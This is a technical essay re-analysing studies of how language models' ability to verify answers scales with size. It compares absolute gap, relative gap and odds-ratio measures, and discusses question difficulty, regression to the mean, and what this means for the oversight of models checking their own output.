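Much of the evidence that verification improves with scale comes from *Mind the Gap*, by Yuda Song and colleagues. They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used base models, which have had only pre-training, because later training can change a model's behavior in ways unrelated to its size.

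1. The model writes 128 answers to each question.
2. The same model judges each answer once. In the method called CoT-Score, it writes a justification of up to 50 words and then gives a score from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers keep the answers that reach a threshold, such as 8, and compare their accuracy with that of all the answers.

The absolute gap is the difference in accuracy. For the relative gap, they divide the gain on each question by 1 − p, the distance to a perfect score, and average the results over all questions. They argue that the absolute gap is a poor measure for strong models. A model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

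The main tests were GSM8K, with 1,320 grade-school math problems, and MATH, with 5,000 competition problems. The absolute gap showed no clear trend with pre-training compute. The relative gap rose with compute under some ways of judging, including CoT-Score, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it is linear in the logarithm of compute.

They repeated the GSM8K experiment on the Qwen-1.5 models with more and less random sampling. The trend remained, except for one model in the more random condition. It was less consistent in models trained to follow instructions. Llama-2-Chat showed the trend, though with only three models, and Qwen-1.5-Chat and Qwen-2.5-Instruct did not. They had expected noisier results from these models, partly because some may already have learned from their own filtered answers. But people mostly use instruction-trained models, so the result for base models may not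 carry over to the models that need oversight.

Later papers do not always mention that only the relative gap rose. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites the study as showing that the gap "scales with model size", and gives this as a reason to expect its training method to work better on larger models. The method's win rate against the untrained model did rise from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion, but this measures the effect of training, not the gap.

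### How the relative gap rises by itself

Suppose a filter accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, whatever the question. If the pass rate is 0.5, then out of 100 answers it keeps 45 correct and 30 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The absolute gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 10/50, or 20%. In general, for a filter that accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones,

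accuracy after filtering = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The same filter gives very different results at other pass rates.

| Pass rate | Accuracy after filtering | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap | Accuracy after ÷ before | Odds after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.3% | 4.3 | 4.8% | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 10.0 | 20.0% | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 85.7% | 5.7 | 28.6% | 1.07 | 1.5 |

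As the pass rate goes up, the absolute gap rises and then falls, the relative gap rises, and the proportional increase in accuracy falls. The last column stays the same. The odds are the number of correct answers per wrong answer, p/(1 − p). A filter that keeps 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 at any pass rate.

Dividing the absolute gap by 1 − p removes its ceiling, but the result still depends on the pass rate p. If k is the odds ratio t/f, the relative gap is p(k − 1)/(1 + p(k − 1)), which rises from zero at p = 0 toward 1 − 1/k, here one third, as p approaches 1. For best-of-2, dividing the gain by 1 − p leaves p(2A − 1), which is proportional to the pass rate. We should therefore expect the relative gap to rise as models get better at answering, even if they get no better at judging.

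Zhou and colleagues use another scale, the share of the accuracy difference between a weaker and a stronger generator that disappears when the same verifier filters both models' answers. They report values above 100%, where the weaker generator overtakes the stronger one, and negative values, where the difference grows. The filter in the table would narrow the difference between generators with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.8 by 14%, but widen it by 14% for pass rates of 0.1 and 0.5. A negative value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the verifier is worse at judging the weaker model's answers.

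### The GSM8K results as odds ratios

*Mind the Gap* does not report odds ratios, but they can be calculated from its accuracies and absolute gaps. The first four columns below are the published results for CoT-Score with a threshold of 8, and the last column gives the odds ratios calculated here.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap (%) | Odds ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
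| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.31 | −0.01 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.81 | 0.95 | 3.10 | 1.04 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.21 | 2.14 | 6.92 | 1.09 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.17 | 1.84 | 5.50 | 1.08 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.87 | 1.69 | 8.00 | 1.08 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.25 | 1.84 | 8.40 | 1.09 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.55 | 2.47 | 14.96 | 1.14 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.64 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.57 | 0.97 | 1.79 | 1.06 |
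| Llama-2 70B | 48.42 | 3.44 | 12.22 | 1.15 |

The relative gap is not strictly monotonic, although the paper describes it that way. It falls from 6.92% to 5.50% between the 4B and 7B models of Qwen-1.5, and from 8.12% to −0.35% between the same models with a threshold of 9. The overall trend is still clearly upward.

Some of the rise in the relative gap disappears on the odds scale. From the 7B to the 14B model, the relative gap grows from 5.50% to 8.00% while the odds ratio stays at 1.08. The odds ratio is nearly flat across the four models from 4B to 32B, and grows mainly among the smallest models and again at 72B.

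By a rough calculation, higher accuracy alone explains between a fifth and three-fifths of the rise, depending on which model's odds ratio is held fixed. Dividing each model's absolute gap by its overall error rate gives 1.4% for the 1.8B model and 9.7% for the 72B model. The 72B model's figure would be 3.2% with the 1.8B model's odds ratio, and the 1.8B model's figure would be 4.5% with the 72B model's odds ratio.

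The rest may well be real improvement in judging. The odds ratio also rises in the other families, from 1.03 to 1.16 in Qwen-2, from 1.09 to 1.15 in both Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, and from 1.08 to 1.17 in Yi-1.5. In all six families in the GSM8K table, the largest model has a higher odds ratio than the smallest.

These odds ratios are only approximate because they pool questions of different difficulty. Suppose half the questions have a pass rate of 0.1 and half have 0.9, and a filter multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 on each question. Average accuracy rises from 50% to 53.7%, so the pooled odds ratio is only 1.16. The true ratios on single questions are therefore probably further from 1 than those in the table. The mix of easy and hard questions surely also differs between models, which could create or hide part of the trend.

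The relative gap avoids this problem because it is computed separately for each question, but a few questions near the ceiling can dominate its average. If a filter lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.90 on one question, the error rate doubles and the relative gap is −100%. If the filter raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 on another question, the relative gap is +20%. Averaged over the two questions, the absolute gap is +2.5 points but the relative gap is −40%. This effect may explain why the Qwen-1.5 7B model has a relative gap of −0.35% at a threshold of 9, although its absolute gap there is +0.70 points. The relative gap is undefined on questions that the model always gets right.

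### Sudoku as the floor case

Song and colleagues also tested models on 288 sudoku puzzles with a 4 × 4 grid. Only some of the largest models had appreciable gaps, even though a filled grid is easy to check and solving sudoku in general is computationally hard.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Absolute gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.09 | −0.07 |
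| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82 | 16.99 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.63 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.68 | 5.50 |

The smaller Qwen-2 models were at the floor, where a gap is hard to see, so the ability to check a sudoku may not appear as suddenly between 7 and 72 billion parameters as the Qwen-2 results alone suggest. In best-of-2, the floor would be enough to explain the lack of a visible gap, because even a perfect judge can at most double the accuracy, and the 7B model could not have gained more than about 2 points. A filter over 128 answers has more room to improve accuracy, because at a uniform pass rate of 2.09% there would be two or three correct answers per puzzle on average.

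The floor explains part of the jump but probably not all of it. Filtering multiplied the 72B model's odds by about 3.6. The same odds ratio would have given the 7B model a gap of about 5 points and the 1.5B model about 1.6, but their actual gaps were close to zero. The two Llama models are more direct evidence that a low pass rate did not by itself prevent a gain. Their accuracy was almost the same and lower than that of Qwen-2 7B, yet Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points and Llama-3 70B lost 0.84.

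Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen many checks of math solutions in pre-training but few checks of sudokus, and lacked the reasoning ability to make up for it. They acknowledge that this explanation is mostly post hoc. They note that where sudoku accuracy improved, it rose by 50% to 300%, far more than in math. Proportional increases tend to be large when accuracy starts near zero, but the difference also holds on the odds scale. For Qwen-2 72B, the odds ratio is 3.6 on sudoku and 1.16 on GSM8K.

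Floor and ceiling effects cannot explain the study's result on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions. The three larger Qwen-2 models answered between 14% and 41% correctly, which leaves plenty of headroom, and their gaps were all below one point. A gap near zero in the middle of the range will be near zero on any reasonable scale. This is good evidence that the verification method used there did not work on these questions. Other methods might still work, since *The Future of Facts* found a gap on facts it had taught the models.

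### Trends that vanish when the scale changes

Psychologists encountered this problem decades ago. In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. A gap that changes with model size is an interaction between verification and size, because filtering or best-of-2 raises accuracy by different amounts in small and large models.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considers a memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. The probability of recall falls further in one condition than in the other. The larger drop may not mean faster forgetting, because forgetting is a loss of stored information, and recall probability may not be proportional to the information stored. Loftus draws four curves that could relate recall probability to stored information. The difference in forgetting remains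 under two of them, vanishes under the third, and reverses under the fourth.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example of how equal differences on one scale can be unequal on another. On a 100-kilometer trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

An interaction is removable if some order-preserving transformation of the scores makes it disappear. The three scales for the generation-verification gap differ by such transformations. On a single question, a constant absolute gap means equal steps in accuracy, a constant relative gap means equal steps in the logarithm of the error rate, and a constant odds ratio means equal steps in log-odds. As the pass rate goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the gap from the example filter shrinks on the first scale, grows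 on the second and stays constant on the third. No data can show which of these is the true trend in verifying ability, because that depends on how ability translates into accuracy.

Only crossovers hold under every such transformation. If verification lowered the accuracy of small models and raised that of large ones, no change of scale could remove the difference. The same would be true if D were above C in small models and below it in large ones. It is therefore safer to judge whether critiques ever overtake flaw scores than how fast they are catching up.

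Crossovers are uncommon. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions published in one year of a psychology journal and classified only four as nonremovable. They also warn about interactions in which one group shows no effect. Formally, a change of scale can't remove these, but near a floor or ceiling a real effect can easily be too small to detect. The GSM8K result for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with an accuracy of 11% and a gap of −0.01 points, is such a case, so it can't establish that small models are unable to verify.

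Some removable interactions become informative if one knows roughly how ability translates into accuracy. Loftus shows that if accuracy flattens out as ability increases, as it must near a ceiling, then a gap that widens as accuracy rises means the difference in ability must widen too. If the gap shrinks, the difference in ability could be growing, shrinking or staying the same. From the 14B to the 72B model of Qwen-1.5, the absolute gap on GSM8K widens from 1.69 to 2.47 points as accuracy rises from 64% to 75%. On overall accuracy, the gap between these two model sizes widens on all three scales. The absolute gap widens by less than one point, however, so the change still has to be larger than the noise.

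Researchers can avoid much of the problem by comparing models with equal accuracy. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend this for people, for example by giving slower learners more study time until everyone starts from the same level. With models, researchers could give the larger ones harder questions. The GSM8K table contains four models with accuracies between 48% and 51%, so the choice of scale hardly affects how they compare. Their absolute gaps are 3.44 points for Llama-2 70B, 2.78 for Qwen-2 1.5B, 2.14 for Qwen-1.5 4B and 2.09 for Llama-3.1 8B. The largest model has the largest gap, but the smallest model has the second largest. Because these models differ in much more than size, the comparison is only weak evidence against a general trend with size, and it gives little support for one.

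### Which scale suits oversight

The absolute gap is among the most useful measures for someone deciding whether to use a verifier. It shows how many more answers will be correct, and costs and harms depend on the number of errors. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to interpreting an interaction this way, as long as the interpretation isn't extended to the underlying ability. For this purpose, a gap that shrinks near the ceiling is good news because fewer errors remain to be caught.

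The argument for using the relative gap is stronger when the remaining errors are serious. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.5% is a change of half a percentage point on the absolute scale, but it halves the number of accidents if each error can cause one. The relative gap captures this, and the argument about the model with 99% accuracy is a good one. However, the relative gap rises with accuracy even when the verifier accepts the same shares of correct and wrong answers as before. Researchers can use it to test whether filtering removes a larger share of errors in larger models, but not whether larger models are better at judging.

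The odds ratio comes closer to measuring judging skill, but it isn't neutral. It stays the same whenever the verifier's acceptance rates do, but a stronger model's wrong answers are probably harder to recognize, so a constant odds ratio may hide real progress. It also doesn't measure how many correct answers the filter rejects. A filter that accepts 9% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones has the same odds ratio, 1.5, as one that accepts 90% and 60%. Wagenmakers and colleagues also point out that there is no special reason to think a pattern that looks simple in log-odds describes the underlying process.

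The worry behind the CD gap concerns the share of flawed answers the model can detect and the share for which it can tell a human what is wrong. Neither share changes merely because flawed answers become rarer, and together they are a better basis for judging whether oversight keeps up than any single gap. Studies should report both, along with the pass rate and the share of correct answers the verifier accepts. For yes/no filters, the pass rate and the acceptance rates for correct and flawed answers are enough to calculate the absolute gap, relative gap and odds ratio on a question. For best-of-2, the pass rate and the ranking accuracy are enough.

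## The mix of easy and hard questions

A model with an average pass rate of 50% might solve every question half the time, or it might always solve half the questions and never solve the rest. A perfect judge choosing between two of the model's answers to each question would raise accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first case and not at all in the second. The tables in the previous section don't show this effect because they gave every question the same pass rate. As models grow, the mix of easy and hard questions changes along with the average pass rate.

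### Headroom and the spread of pass rates

On a single question with pass rate p, the headroom for best-of-2 is p(1 − p). Let P be the average pass rate over a set of questions. The average of p(1 − p) is P minus the average of p², and the average of p² is P² plus the variance of the pass rates. Hence

average headroom = P(1 − P) − variance of the pass rates.

All four question sets below have an average pass rate of 50%.

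| Pass rates in the set | Variance | Headroom (points) | Gain at A = 0.75 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every question | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 on half, 0.9 on half | 0.16 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 0 on half, 1 on half | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same split, dividing the variance of a test score into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the answers. For pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. When answers are simply right or wrong, the second part exactly equals the best-of-2 headroom. Miller treats this randomness as noise and recommends averaging over several answers to reduce it, but a verifier can raise the score only if answers to the same question vary in correctness.

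Miller also warns against reducing this noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In one of his examples, a model takes a true/false test on which its pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer, so every pass rate becomes 0 or 1. The average stays at 50%, but the headroom drops from 16.7 points to zero. If the pass rates run from 1/3 to 1 instead, accuracy rises from 67% to 75% while the headroom drops from 18.5 points to zero. *Mind the Gap* reports that gains from verification are smaller at a lower temperature, probably because the answers are less diverse.

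The mix also determines which questions count most in a pooled gain. Best-of-2 weights the judging skill on each question by p(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate on that question. A question with a pass rate of 0.5 therefore counts almost three times as much as one at 0.1 or 0.9, and a question the model always or never solves doesn't count. As a result, a pooled gain mainly reflects how well a model judges answers to questions that are moderately difficult for it, and these questions differ between a small model and a large one.

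### When the pooled trend differs from the trend in every group

Suppose a model's pass rate on each test question is 0.1 (hard), 0.5 (medium) or 0.9 (easy). As models improve, questions move from hard to medium and from medium to easy. Suppose also that ranking accuracy on every question is 0.75 for the small model, 0.70 for the mid-sized one and 0.80 for the large one.

| Model | Hard / medium / easy questions | Gain on hard | Gain on medium | Gain on easy | Pooled gain |
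|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% / 20% / 0% | 4.5 | 12.5 | – | 6.1 |
| Middle | 20% / 60% / 20% | 3.6 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Large | 0% / 10% / 90% | – | 15.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 |

From the small to the middle model, the gain shrinks on both hard and medium questions, but the pooled gain grows because more questions are in the medium group. From the middle to the large model, the gain grows in both groups the models share, but the pooled gain shrinks because most questions have become easy. Someone who saw only the last column would be wrong about the direction of both changes in judging skill.

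This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data reverses the trend in each part. Adding more questions in the same mix won't remove the error, because it comes from the mix and not from chance.

### How difficulty affects verification

Zhou and colleagues studied the effect of difficulty directly. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and verifier. The questions were 2,347 math problems from eight benchmarks, 1,196 questions from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and 901 questions on reasoning in natural language from three other benchmarks.

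1. Each model writes 64 answers to every question, and the researchers compare the final answers with the answer key.
2. A question's difficulty is its pass rate averaged over all 15 models, so a high value means an easy question.
3. From each model's 64 answers to a question, the researchers pick eight for judging, four correct and four wrong where possible.
4. Every model judges the answers of all 15 models, writing out its reasoning before it gives a verdict of correct or incorrect.

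They then divided the questions into four equal groups by difficulty. The true positive rate rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, in all three subject areas and across model families. The true negative rate showed no clear trend. Verifiers rejected a larger share of correct answers on hard questions, but were not consistently worse at catching wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a verifier often solves the question itself and compares the results. On one probability question, GPT-4o as verifier arrived at 1/5 and rejected the generator's correct answer of 1/3. When another model searched GPT-4o's written checks for mistakes like this, it found them in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard questions. This supports the explanation, but most of the wrongful rejections remain unexplained.

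The mix of generators also changes with difficulty, because weak models write few of the correct answers to hard questions and strong models write few of the wrong answers to easy ones. According to the same study, errors by weak generators are easier to catch. This should raise the true negative rate on easy questions, so the flat trend could hide a rate that falls for any given generator as questions get easier. The trend in the true positive rate is more reliable, since verifiers accepted correct answers from strong generators slightly more often, which works against the pattern the researchers found.

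Unlike the other models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before answering, caught more wrong answers as questions became easier. The flat true negative rate may therefore be specific to models that reason briefly, whereas most of the newest models reason at length.

### Solving skill and verifying skill

Zhou and colleagues found that, across all questions, verification performance rose roughly linearly with the share of questions a model solved. They measured verification by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. When they split the questions into ten ranges of difficulty, the relation depended on the range.

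On medium questions, with average pass rates of 0.4 to 0.5, verification improved steadily with solving skill, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard questions, with pass rates of 0.1 to 0.3, balanced accuracy in math improved at first and then leveled off at about 0.65, while in the other areas it hardly changed. On easy questions, with pass rates of 0.8 to 0.9, the relation between solving and verification was linear up to a solving score of about 0.9. Above that score, small differences in solving went with large differences in verification.

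The steep part on easy questions is partly due to the scale. Going from 90% to 99% correct looks small, but it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 11, as much as going from 50% to 92%. The solving score also can't separate the models near its ceiling. In the easiest range, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost every question but differed by about 0.1 in balanced accuracy.

Some verifiers did worse than a coin flip on hard reasoning questions, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the multiple-choice format. A verifier that always picks a wrong option, and accepts only answers matching its own, rejects every correct answer. With three options, a wrong answer matches the verifier's choice half the time, so the true negative rate is 0.5 and the balanced accuracy is 0.25. The same verifier would get 0.44 with ten options and close to 0.5 on open questions, where two wrong answers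 rarely coincide. Comparisons of hard questions across subjects can therefore reflect the number of options as much as the difficulty.

Using the same definition of difficulty for every model doesn't give them equal headroom either. Math problems with an average pass rate between 0.2 and 0.3 count as hard, but Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of them and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. If a model's pass rate were the same on each of these problems, it would have 24 points of headroom whether it solved 60% or 40%, but a weak model that solved 2% would have only 2 points.

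In their filtering experiments, Zhou and colleagues instead defined difficulty by each generator's own pass rate. Gains from filtering fell to 10 points or less on both the easiest and the hardest questions, whether GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was the verifier, and the difference between the two verifiers shrank. They conclude that larger verifiers offer little extra on these questions. Some of this follows from arithmetic. Two filters might both accept 90% of correct answers, while one accepts 60% of wrong answers and the other 30%. The stricter filter would then gain 15 points more than the other at a pass rate of 0.5, but only 6 more at 0.05 and less than 2 more at 0.95.

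### When the same answers define difficulty and measure the gap

Sorting questions by a model's results and then measuring the gap on the same results creates a separate error. A question can land in the hard group because it is hard or because the model was unlucky. The luck doesn't repeat when the model answers again, so scores in the extreme groups move back toward the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

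Suppose a model's true pass rate is 0.5 on every question and it writes four answers to each. A researcher calls a question hard if at most one answer is correct, medium if two are, and easy if three or four are. The researcher can estimate headroom from K answers, c of them correct, as c(K − c)/(K(K − 1)). This is the chance that, when two answers are drawn at random without replacement, the first is wrong and the second is right.

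| Correct answers out of four | Share of questions | Pass rate in these answers | Headroom in these answers (points) | Headroom in new answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 31% | 20% | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 38% | 50% | 33 | 25 |
| 3 or 4 | 31% | 80% | 20 | 25 |

The gap seems to peak at medium difficulty, even though all the questions are equally hard. In real data, this false peak would add to the true peak that p(1 − p) produces.

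The remedy is to sort the questions into easy and hard using one set of answers and measure the gap using another. With 64 answers per question, a researcher could sort with 32 and measure with the other 32, then swap the halves and average the results. Chance will still put some questions in the wrong group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are, but it can no longer create a difference between groups where none exists.

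Zhou and colleagues drew the eight answers to be judged from the same 64 they used to define difficulty. This overlap probably matters little for their main results. Each question's difficulty is averaged over 15 models and 960 answers, so its standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. The overlap also affects true positive and true negative rates less than gains, because the true positive rate is calculated only from correct answers and the true negative rate only from wrong ones. It is more likely to matter when difficulty is defined as one generator's pass rate, whose standard error can reach 6 percentage points with 64 answers.

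The researchers also repeated their analysis with a measure of difficulty that needs no answer key. Qwen2.5-3B answered each question eight times, and they measured how much its final answers varied by dividing the entropy of the answers by its maximum possible value. The result is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if all differ. If five agree, two others agree with each other and one differs from the rest, it is 0.43. The findings on acceptance rates and solving skill held up. The check is useful, but the measure counts a question as easy when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

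### Comparing models on a common mix

Stratifying means reporting the gap separately for groups of questions of similar difficulty. It assumes that the questions within each group are similar enough that their mix doesn't matter. The researcher must also choose how to define difficulty. Grouping questions by their average pass rate over many models means every model is compared on the same questions, but a strong model will have a higher pass rate in each group than a weak one. Grouping them by each model's own pass rate gives the models equal headroom within each group, but they are then compared on different questions, and the ones a strong model solves half the time are probably harder to judge than the ones a weak model solves half the time. A trend is more convincing if it appears under both definitions.

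Reweighting combines the groups into one number by giving every model the same mix of questions. In the example with three models, the small and middle models both have hard and medium questions. Weighting those two groups equally gives gains of 8.5 points for the small model and 6.8 for the middle one, which correctly shows a decline. But the large model has no hard questions and the small one has no easy questions, so only the medium group can be used to compare all three. Reweighting requires every model to have enough questions in every group that receives weight. If the trends differ between groups, the result also depends on the mix the researcher picks.

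Item response models, which come from educational testing, avoid groups by estimating a difficulty for every question and an ability for every model. In the simplest version,

log-odds of a correct response = ability − difficulty.

A model of ability 1 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time and one of difficulty 3 only 12% of the time. To study the gap, a researcher could estimate separate abilities for answering and verifying, then see how the difference between them changes with model size.

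This approach can use questions of any difficulty, but it relies on the strong assumptions that all models find the same questions hard, apart from chance, and that a single number describes each ability. Yes/no verdicts also need an extra term for guessing. Even then, the data can't show whether a model's verifying ability exceeds its answering ability, because adding 2 to every model's verifying ability and to the difficulty of every verification question leaves all the predictions unchanged. Models can still be compared on the difference between the two abilities, but only if a unit of ability is the same size on both scales, as the simple model assumes. More flexible versions, which let some questions separate strong from weak models more sharply than others, would need a further assumption to fix the units.

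### Factual questions

These methods work less well on factual questions because a fact's difficulty depends on a model's training data. A model may correctly answer a question about an obscure date that was missing from a stronger model's training data. Pass rates on individual questions may also be close to 0 or 1, which leaves little headroom even when average accuracy is intermediate.

Song and colleagues expected no gap on facts, reasoning that a model that never learned an answer has nothing to check it against. They tested 21 base models on 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions. Accuracy ranged from 6% to 46%, and the absolute gap ranged from −2.3 to +0.8 points. They concluded that the task was "unimprovable". But they tried only one way of judging. The model labeled each answer correct or incorrect without writing any reasoning, and the score was the probability it gave to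 "correct". On GSM8K, this method was less reliable than written judgments, and it lowered the accuracy of some medium-sized models.

The average accuracies don't determine how much headroom the models had. At an accuracy of 41%, best-of-2 headroom could be anything from zero to 24 points. Llama-2 13B must have had some, because filtering lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, which is possible only if it gave both correct and wrong answers to some questions. The near-zero gaps could still mean either that the models judged badly or that they had little headroom.

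*The Future of Facts* offers another explanation, that a gap exists only while a model is partway through learning a fact. The evidence comes from its experiment with invented facts, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. There were 25 facts in each of six categories, such as medicine and politics. The researchers trained Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact, and tested both abilities after every pass through the data. To offset any tendency to say yes, they asked both whether a proposed answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. They also asked control questions about real drugs and similar topics to check that the models had not begun to give the invented answers everywhere.

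With little exposure, the models could neither produce nor verify the facts. Verification improved first, which opened a gap. In most models the gap closed again as both abilities approached their maximum, but the smaller Phi-4 model kept a gap throughout. The larger models generally needed less exposure. The training loss fell smoothly the whole time, so it didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

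Scaling could therefore widen or narrow a factual gap. Suppose the gap is 40 points for facts in the middle stage and zero for all others. On well-known facts, the share in the middle stage might fall from 40% in a small model to 10% in a large one, which would shrink the average gap from 16 points to 4. On obscure facts, the share might rise from 10% to 40%, which would widen the average gap from 4 points to 16.

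The same study looked for these stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using events from 2002 to 2024 as a stand-in for exposure. It tested 100 closing values of the S&P 500 stock index per year, 50 basketball scores and 40 lottery draws. Both abilities were high for most index values and recent games. They were lower for older events and never fully converged for lottery numbers. Older and newer events differ in more than press coverage, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts. Judging an answer may also sometimes take less knowledge than producing it. The false basketball scores differed from the true ones by up to 10 points, so a model that knew only which team had won could reject some of them.

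The average gap across the three kinds of events appears to widen as models get smaller. The first three columns of numbers below are the published results, which do not correct for guessing. The last column rescales verification so that guessing scores 0 and perfect judging scores 1, then subtracts generation.

| Model | Generation | Verification | Published gap | Gap corrected for guessing (calculated) |
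|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.02 |

The widening disappears after the correction. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest published gap, although its verdicts are worse than chance. A model can still have a gap on some questions when its pooled gap is near zero. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. The correction lowers its balanced accuracy from 84% to 68%, which leaves a gap of 18 points.

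*The Future of Facts* explains the result on Natural Questions by suggesting that the models had already learned those facts well enough for the gap to close. Accuracy was at most 46%, so this can't be true of most of the questions. A mixture would fit better, where the models had learned some facts thoroughly, most of the rest hardly at all, and few in between.

The two studies also differ in who proposes the answer, which is someone else in *The Future of Facts* and the model itself in *Mind the Gap*. Suppose GPT 5.4 ranks a right score above a wrong one 84% of the time. If it had a 50% chance of producing the right score for every game, best-of-2 would raise its accuracy by 17 percentage points. If it always produced the right score for half the games and never for the rest, best-of-2 would gain nothing, even though the model might recognize many of the missing scores when a user supplied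 them.

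## A model's own answers or a fixed set of answers

When each model judges its own answers, larger and smaller models are tested on different material. Researchers can avoid this by giving every model the same fixed set of answers, which shows whether larger models are better at verifying. Testing models on their own answers shows instead whether larger models catch more of their own flaws. A larger model may be better at verifying and still not catch more of them if its flaws are subtler.

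Testing a model on its own answers is closer to what oversight needs. A developer who uses a model to check its own output, or trains it against its own critiques, has to know how many flaws in that output the model will catch. A fixed set of answers is better for explaining a trend, because every model judges the same flaws. If models of every size catch the same share of their own flaws, larger models may be no better at judging, or their judging may be improving just as fast as their flaws get harder to see.

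### How subtler errors can hide better judging

Suppose the log-odds that a model detects a flaw equal the model's verifying skill minus the flaw's subtlety. With each step up in model size, skill rises by 1.0 and the subtlety of the flaws in the model's own answers rises by 0.9. The smallest model detects 27% of the flaws in its own answers, which is a log-odds of −1. The table gives the detection rate for each pair of judge and author, with rates for a model's own answers in bold.

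| Judge | Answers by size 1 | Answers by size 2 | Answers by size 3 | Answers by size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1 | **27%** | 13% | 6% | 2% |
| Size 2 | 50% | **29%** | 14% | 6% |
| Size 3 | 73% | 52% | **31%** | 15% |
| Size 4 | 88% | 75% | 55% | **33%** |

Both methods measure the same four models correctly, but each shows only part of the table. With the smallest model's answers as a fixed set, detection rises from 27% to 50%, 73% and 88% (the first column), but when each model judges its own answers, it rises only from 27% to 29%, 31% and 33% (the diagonal).

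The diagonal can't show why detection barely improves. Its log-odds rise by 0.1 with each step up in size, which is the growth in skill minus the growth in subtlety. If skill grew by 0.2 and subtlety by 0.1, the diagonal would be the same, but the first column would be 27%, 31%, 35% and 40%. If skill didn't grow and errors became slightly less subtle, the diagonal would again be the same, and the first column would stay at 27%.

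A single off-diagonal cell can distinguish these cases if skill and subtlety add up in this simple way. The size 2 model detects 50% of the flaws in the size 1 model's answers in the first case, 31% in the second and 27% in the third. Also having the size 1 model judge the size 2 model's answers would test that additive assumption.

### What the published grids show

Three of the studies discussed so far include grids of this kind. In the largest, Zhou and colleagues paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators in each of three subject areas. As generators got stronger, verifiers accepted slightly more of the correct answers and rejected far fewer of the wrong ones. In math, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, so its odds of catching an error fell by a factor of ten. The pattern held for nearly all verifiers, including two that reasoned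 at length, and under different verification prompts.

Part of the drop for Qwen2.5-72B may occur because it shares a model family with Qwen3-32B but not with Llama-3.1-8B. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that strong models were more useful for checking answers from other families. But a shared family can't explain why verifiers from other families also caught fewer of the strong generators' errors.

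The true negative rate also exaggerates the loss of judging skill, because a verifier that accepts more correct answers and more wrong ones has partly just become more lenient. Suppose the verifier's true positive rate rose from 0.90 to 0.98 while its true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17. If its scores for correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, its ranking accuracy would fall from 0.89 to 0.78, which is a substantial decline but smaller than the true negative rate suggests.

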